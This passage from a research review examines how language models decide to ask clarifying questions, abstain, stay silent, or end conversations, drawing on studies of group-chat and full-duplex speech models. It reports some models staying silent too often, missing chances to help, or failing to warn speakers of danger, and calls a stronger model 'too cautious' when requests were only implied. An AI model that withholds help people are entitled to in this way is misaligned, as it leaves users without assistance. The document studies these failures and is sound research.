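The model can also ask about the wrong thing, because its questions come from differences between the programs it has written. If two programs share a basic misreading of the prompt and differ only in how they handle empty lists, the model asks about empty lists. The user's answer resolves that difference but doesn't correct the misreading.

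Richter and Papadakis report that total failures on ambiguous MBPP tasks fell from 63.6% to 48.7% with clarifying questions. But the share of tasks where the generated programs agreed on a wrong solution rose from 23.0% to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% by the end. The procedure stops when the programs agree, so every remaining failure is of this kind. These errors are harder to detect because the programs no longer disagree.

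More samples would catch some of these cases. Software would need about 300 matching samples per task to be 95% sure that the next program has less than a 1% chance of differing. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for one run of MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task.

This procedure works by prompting, but ClarifyCoder uses the same approach to generate examples for training models to ask questions. Such examples would tend to leave out the requests that a model consistently misreads, which are where it most needs to learn to ask.

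### Gaps the training didn't cover

A model that has learned to abstain on maths problems with a missing number may not do so when a medical question omits the patient's age. There is little evidence on whether abstention carries over to other kinds of question. The researchers who rewarded efficient reasoning tested their models on new questions from the same two benchmarks they had trained on, and the test prompt warned that information might be missing. Pranav M R and colleagues covered only image requests.

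Moon tested the narrower question of whether a model trained with some confidence thresholds would follow others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with two thresholds didn't follow new ones consistently, and it stopped abstaining as it had learned to when one line was added to the prompt. After training with four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still broke the rule it was trained on too often.

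Earlier attempts to train a single model to handle every threshold also failed, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). One team blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once, and another argued that one model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty.

Software can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, then corrected the probability it gave to "yes" using questions with known answers. The software released the answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never release more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method clearly beat letting the model decide with the "I abstain" line.

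But that comparison based the correction on known answers to the same questions. When Moon based it on TriviaQA's quiz questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering the model the words "I abstain".

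## Can a model say nothing at all?

A chat model can produce an empty turn, but in ordinary chat this almost never happens, and Anthropic treats it as a fault when it does. In group chats and spoken conversations, however, a participant should be quiet much of the time. Developers therefore train models for those settings to produce silence as a normal output, and then have trouble getting them to speak at the right moments.

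### How unlikely is an empty turn?

*The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a post on a developer's personal blog, measures two small Google chat models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-3-1b. The developer wrote 60 prompts: 20 ordinary questions, 20 requests for silence such as "Say nothing", and 20 edge cases, including an empty message.

For 54 of the prompts, the end token's probability at the first position appeared as 0.0%. The underlying scores give a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Gemma-2 and 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Gemma-3. At Gemma-2's rate, sampling would produce one empty reply in about 7 billion.

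That is nearly 800,000 times lower than the typical figure for the base model LLaMA-7B. LLaMA's end token marks the end of a document, whereas Gemma's belongs to the chat template, so it rarely appears in web text. In training conversations, it presumably follows a finished message.

The other six prompts did better:

| Prompt | Probability of the end token at the first position |
|---|---|
| "Your response should be empty" | 0.58% |
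| "Generate no tokens" | 0.23% |
| "Tell me about yourself, but stay silent" | 0.18% |
| An empty message | 0.011% |
| "You must respond with exactly nothing" | 0.0089% |
| A single full stop | 0.0053% |

More insistent wording ("Your output must be empty and contain no characters whatsoever") got Gemma-2 to 3.34%, but the model still produced a line break, which would have looked blank to a user but wasn't technically empty. None of the ten prompts written for this purpose raised Gemma-3 above 0.0%.

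The end token becomes likely only after the model has written something. When told to end the conversation immediately, Gemma-3 wrote "Okay, fine." The end token then had a probability of 61.3%, but the software randomly sampled a line break instead, and the model started a new sentence offering further help.

The developer first suspected that something was blocking the end token at the start of a reply, as Whisper's standard settings do. But adding 50 to the token's score after "Say nothing" made the model stop at once, so nothing was blocking it. Adding only about 23 points would have raised the token's probability from 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about one half.

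The code shown for that test gives the model the words "Say nothing" without the chat template. If the developer took the other measurements the same way, they measure how likely the end token is after a fragment of text, which isn't quite the same as how likely an empty assistant turn is.

### Ten training examples

The developer then trained Gemma-3 on requests for silence paired with empty responses. The probability of the end token on such requests rose to 85.96% after five examples and 99.71% after ten. A version trained on nine examples ended its response immediately for 38 of the 60 prompts. It still answered all 20 ordinary questions and two of the edge cases.

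The speed makes sense because billions of words of training can make a token very unlikely without making it hard to bring back. Instruction tuning barely lowers the score of a wrong token that is already improbable. But when the end token is the right answer, the upward push on its score is proportional to one minus its probability, so an end token with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets nearly the largest possible push.

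*The Silence of the LLaMbs* describes one informal experiment on a model with about a billion parameters. It doesn't report how much the training requests overlapped with the test prompts, or whether the model's answers to ordinary questions got worse. It also tested only explicit requests for silence, not prompts like "Can you remind me to call", where the model would have to infer that waiting was an option.

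The post also guarantees that no language model's training data has ever contained an empty response. Its author had no access to Google's data, and the measurements can't prove this, because a model trained on empty responses to one kind of message could still give them almost no probability after another kind. The claim is plausible for Gemma, but results from two small models can't support the much broader conclusion that prompting can never reliably produce an empty response from a model that wasn't trained on any.

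### When Claude returns nothing

Larger models sometimes produce empty turns without being asked. Anthropic tells developers to expect occasional Claude responses with no content and only two or three tokens, typically after Claude has used a tool.

In the documentation's example, a user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678. Claude calls a calculator, and the application sends back 6912. Suppose the application also adds text, such as "Here's the result", after every tool result. The user then appears to speak after each result, and Claude follows that pattern by ending its turn without stating the sum.

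An application can also cause an empty turn by sending Claude's finished reply back with nothing added. Claude has nothing left to write, so the end token is a sensible prediction. Retrying the same request doesn't help. Anthropic advises developers to send tool results on their own and, if that fails, to add a new user message such as "Please continue".

Both causes fit what Gemma did after "Okay, fine." A model produces the end token when the conversation so far looks like a point where a reply has finished. In its documentation, Anthropic doesn't list unfinished or ambiguous messages as a cause of empty turns or say how often such turns occur.

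### A token for silence

In a group chat, the simplest design calls the model after every message, and each call has to return at least one token. When the model shouldn't speak, it can return a silence token, which the software recognises and hides. To the people in the chat, this looks the same as an empty turn, but the end token still marks the end of a reply, and developers can measure or adjust the probability of silence separately.

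In *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) tried this with a fantasy role-playing game. They collected 10,917 conversations among three people, each playing a character such as a tavern owner or a talking mouse, and trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to play any of the characters. At each turn, the model gave each character either a line of dialogue or the silence token.

Only one of the three characters speaks at a time, so silence was the right output in two-thirds of the examples. Models trained on the full data tended to stay silent all the time. The researchers tried discarding some of the silent examples. Their best version discarded 90% of them, so about one in six of the remaining examples was silent.

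Even that version predicted the next speaker correctly only 36.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A much smaller model trained only to name the next speaker reached 54.4%. The highest achievable accuracy is low, though, because more than one person could often reasonably have spoken next.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

*DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model an easier task. An AI participant called Nexus listens to a group and speaks only when it has something useful to add. In one conversation, four people wonder why the American emergency number is 911, and Nexus corrects two of them who credit the Titanic's radio operators.

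A language model wrote these conversations. The researchers built a set of about 88,000 examples and trained Llama 3 8B on them with a masked loss:

loss = −(1/*M*) × Σ *m*ᵢ × log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if token tᵢ is a silence token or part of a message from Nexus, and 0 if it is part of a human's message. *M* is the number of tokens for which *m*ᵢ is 1. The model reads the whole conversation but learns to predict only Nexus's messages and silences. Instruction tuning also excludes the user's words from the training targets, but here the right response to most messages is silence.

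Suppose Nexus sees ten messages from people, stays silent after nine and writes a 40-token reply to the other. The loss covers 49 tokens, nine for silence and 40 for the reply. Only the silence tokens and the first token of the reply determine whether Nexus speaks, and nine of those ten are silence. The model therefore gets plenty of practice at staying silent and at wording a reply, but little at recognising when to start one.

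The trained model stayed silent in 96.59% of the turns where it should have, compared with 81.72% for the same model given only an instruction. This measure leaves out the turns where Nexus should have spoken, so a program that never spoke would score 100%.

Patel and colleagues also tested a separate small classifier that decides when to call the language model. It correctly stayed silent 93.18% of the time, took about a fifth as long per message, and needed 0.47 GB of memory instead of 15.47 GB. Most messages in a group chat need no reply, so the savings would add up quickly.

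### Staying silent too often

In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They had GPT-4 models turn 16,000 questions from Yahoo Answers into group conversations between two to six human speakers and an AI, which gave 216,799 decisions about whether the AI should speak. About 87% of the decisions in the test set were to stay silent. In 86.2% of the cases where the AI should speak, nobody had addressed it, so it had to work out from the discussion that it could help.

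The false interruption rate is the share of turns calling for silence on which a model speaks. The missed intervention rate is the share of turns calling for speech on which it stays silent. The table gives both rates for Llama-3.1-8B and what they would mean in 100 turns, of which 87 call for silence and 13 for speech.

| Version | False interruptions | Missed interventions | Needless interruptions per 100 turns | Missed chances per 100 turns |
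|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 73.1% | 12.8% | 64 | 2 |
| Trained on examples | 4.4% | 52.1% | 4 | 7 |
| Trained on examples, writing the full reply | 0.7% | 76.8% | 1 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 22.7% | 18.6% | 20 | 2 |

When given only an instruction, the model interrupted everyone. Training it on examples nearly eliminated the interruptions, but it then missed about half the occasions when it should have spoken. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama missed 48.8% of them, and models with 1 and 3 billion parameters stopped speaking altogether.

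The model in the third row had to write its contribution, while the others only had to output a token that meant "speak". The results probably differ because the model that writes words divides the probability of speaking among many possible first words, such as "Actually", "That's" and "One". If speaking has a 60% chance in total but no single first word has more than 15%, a silence token with 40% is the most probable token, so greedy decoding picks it. The most probable output of a base model is often empty for the same reason.

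Reinforcement learning cut missed interventions to between 18.6% and 21.8%, depending on the settings, and raised false interruptions to between 19.5% and 22.7%. By the figures in the table, each extra useful contribution came with about 3.7 extra false interruptions. That is an improvement only if missing a chance to help is more than about 3.7 times as bad as interrupting, which may be true in a medical team's meeting but probably isn't among friends planning a holiday. Nama and colleagues had aimed for at most 10% false interruptions, but no version trained this way met that target.

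They credit the improvement to a reward that treats the two mistakes differently. It gives 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, adds small bonuses for good timing and for making the right kind of contribution, and subtracts an extra penalty for false interruptions. But the extra penalty discourages speaking, so it can't explain why the model spoke more. A version trained with only the 1 and −1 points, which treat both mistakes alike, also missed 20.1% of interventions and interrupted falsely 21.3% of the time, almost the same as the rates in the table for the model trained with the full reward.

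The mix of training examples is a better explanation. In this stage the researchers balanced each batch so that half the decisions were to speak, because with the natural mix the model stopped speaking entirely. A model trained on conversations where it should speak half the time will speak too much where it should speak 13% of the time. The researchers in the 2023 role-playing study also had to adjust the share of silent examples. Nama and colleagues suggest setting a threshold on the probability of the "speak" token instead, as with refusal tokens.

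GPT-4 models wrote every conversation in this dataset, including the turns where the AI speaks. A missed intervention therefore means that a model stayed silent where the script had the AI speak. Nobody asked people in a real group whether they would have wanted the help.

### Hiding a code word

A developer can get silence from a chat model without training it. The developer can instruct the model to reply with exactly NO_RESPONSE_NEEDED when a message calls for no reply, and have the application discard any response that matches. The model still generates a reply made of ordinary tokens, so the tiny probability of the end token at the first position doesn't matter.

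Most chat applications display a reply as the model produces it, so the application has to hold back the first few tokens until it can rule out the code word. It also needs a rule for a reply that starts with the code word and then explains why no response was needed.

Getting the model to use the code word at the right times is harder. The "instruction only" tests above used a single symbol as the code word, and their results varied widely. In Nama and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B spoke on 89.7% of the turns that called for silence, while Qwen3-8B, given the same instruction, never spoke at all.

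A stronger model can be too cautious. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts of group conversations and had it choose whether an assistant called Aria should respond. The model chose to respond 94.7% of the time when a request named Aria, but 30.4% of the time when only context showed that the request was meant for Aria.

In a one-to-one chat, a code word could give the model a way to stay silent, which it otherwise lacks. When someone sends "Can you remind me to call", the model returns the code word, and the application shows nothing and waits for the rest of the sentence. But if the user doesn't realise that the message was cut off, both sides end up waiting. The application would need to call the model again after perhaps half a minute, this time without the option of silence, so that it could ask whom the user wants to call.

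### Speech models that choose continuously

Older voice assistants reply when a silence timer runs out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, as Rudaz and colleagues had inferred. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that a timer that ends the user's turn too early cuts them off, while one that ends it too late makes the assistant seem slow.

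The timer also can't start a reply when nobody has spoken. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, which describes a design the AI company announced in May 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to count push-ups. A conventional assistant agrees and then stays silent, because it replies only after a spoken turn ends and the user doesn't speak again.

Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, or nearly so, and don't need the timer. Five times a second, the model from Thinking Machines takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and produces 200 milliseconds of output, which can be silence. The user's pauses and the model's silences stay in the sequence the model reads, so it can keep track of how much time has passed. For example, a user can ask it for a reminder to breathe every four seconds.

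In the company's own measurements, an early version averaged 77.8 on a test that includes interruptions, small acknowledgments such as "mm-hm", background speech and remarks to other people. The six competing setups scored between 39.0 and 54.3.

OpenAI released GPT-Live in ChatGPT in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and it will stay quiet if the user asks. It passes difficult questions to a larger model and can keep talking while it waits for the result. The rest of ChatGPT still works in turns, so a server divides the continuous conversation into messages afterwards, according to Uberti and Malkani. The server is meant not to count a brief "mm hmm" as a separate message.

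The published results for GPT-Live are favourable, but they come from OpenAI and its customers. The Decoder cites OpenAI's figure that people preferred the new model to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, which makes a language-learning app, saw almost 80% fewer interruptions of learners than with earlier turn-based systems. These results don't show whether a tutor that interrupts less also misses more chances to help.

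### Speaking when it's quiet, not when it matters

Researchers have tested smaller full-duplex models that anyone can download. Some of these, such as Moshi and PersonaPlex, produce a text token every 80 milliseconds, and each time they can stay silent by producing a padding token.

Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and made ten versions of each that differed in one sentence. That sentence might be a neutral remark, a direct question, a false claim or a plan to do something dangerous. They shortened the pauses between words to at most 0.12 seconds so that a model couldn't wait for a gap. The table shows how often three of the models started speaking within four seconds of the sentence.

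| What the model heard | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| A direct question | 15% | 34% | 1% |
| A speaker unable to recall a word | 8% | 22% | 0% |
| A false claim | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| An imminent danger | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| A neutral sentence, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% | 98% |

The speaker carried on talking after the question, so the low figures in that row aren't failures. The low figures for danger are more worrying, because a warning does little good once the speaker has gone ahead. Telling the models at the start to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong or dangerous made almost no difference.

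To check whether a silent model had been close to speaking, the researchers added up the probability of every token except padding at each step. In Moshi and PersonaPlex, this total rose after a question or a pause. It was slightly lower after a false claim than after a neutral sentence, so there was no sign that the models were close to objecting.

The models also did badly when they had plenty of time to speak. With ten seconds of silence after the false claim, PersonaPlex spoke 98% of the time, but only 15% of its replies questioned the claim. It always spoke after a danger, but only 7% of its replies contained a warning. Moshi's figures were 14% and 4%. Timing is now built into these models, but PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o still speak mainly in response to a pause, much as the old timer did.

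In a group, that habit makes a model interrupt constantly. Ma and colleagues built 2,000 scenes with three or four synthetic voices and an assistant named Aria. They played the scenes, with short silences between turns, to eight speech systems. Each recording began with spoken instructions about when Aria should answer and when to stay quiet. The table shows results for six of the systems in the version of the test where the request names Aria.

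| System | Began a reply within 5 seconds of a request | Replies with the right answer | Kept quiet when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95% | 45% | 93% |
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | 83% | 23% | 60% |
| Voila | 80% | 1% | 84% |
| PersonaPlex | 76% | 2% | 4% |
| Moshi | 63% | 1% | 28% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1% | 0% | 82% |

PersonaPlex spoke during 96% of the turns that called for silence. Freeze-Omni scores fairly well in the last column mainly because it rarely speaks, and when it does, it is more likely to speak in the wrong place than after a request. MiniCPM-o is the only one of the six that answered most requests and nearly always kept quiet otherwise. It had spoken after almost every pause in the monologues, but it held back here, perhaps because of the spoken instructions or because it could hear other people taking their turns.

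None of the eight systems responded significantly more often to requests that named Aria than to those that didn't. It seems more likely that they didn't register the name than that they inferred from context whom the speaker was addressing, given how freely most of them spoke at other times.

### Silence as a breakdown

A speech model can also fall silent because it has malfunctioned. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played one side of 40 recorded human conversations to full-duplex models for up to an hour. They counted a prolonged silence when a model produced fewer than three words a minute for two minutes in a row. This happened in all 40 of Moshi's conversations and in 85% of PersonaPlex's. Both models also eventually produced gibberish in every conversation.

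The padding tokens are part of the problem, because the models produce a token at every step, even while listening, and so silence uses up memory as fast as speech does. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep the latest 3,000 steps, which is four minutes of conversation, and discard the oldest step as each new one arrives. In Moshi's published training code, every training example starts with an empty memory, so the first step is always there, whereas in real use it is discarded after four minutes.

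To test whether this mattered, the researchers varied which early step the models kept. Keeping the first step prevented gibberish in every run, while keeping any other single step failed at least once. In Moshi, with this change alone, 67.5% of conversations also avoided a prolonged silence.

The researchers then added a second fix, which makes recently used words less likely and gradually lowers the score of the padding token when both the model and the user have been quiet for a long time. With both fixes, prolonged silences fell to 7.5% of conversations for Moshi and 47.5% for PersonaPlex. Nearly all the PersonaPlex conversations that still had a prolonged silence resumed within a minute. The user's side of these conversations was a recording, which can't react when the model goes quiet, as a person would by asking whether it was still there. In live sessions with another language model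 as the partner, prolonged silences fell to 10% or less for both models.

### Ending the conversation

Some systems can go further than leaving a message unanswered and close the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its chat apps, as a last resort with users who are persistently abusive or who keep asking for seriously harmful material after Claude has tried to redirect them. Claude can also end a chat when the user asks it to. The user can't send new messages in the closed conversation but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others.

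GPT-Live has a similar measure that doesn't depend on the model's choice. OpenAI runs safeguards while the model is speaking. If they detect potentially unsafe output, they can steer the model towards a safer reply, show the user additional safety information or, in higher-risk cases, end the voice conversation.
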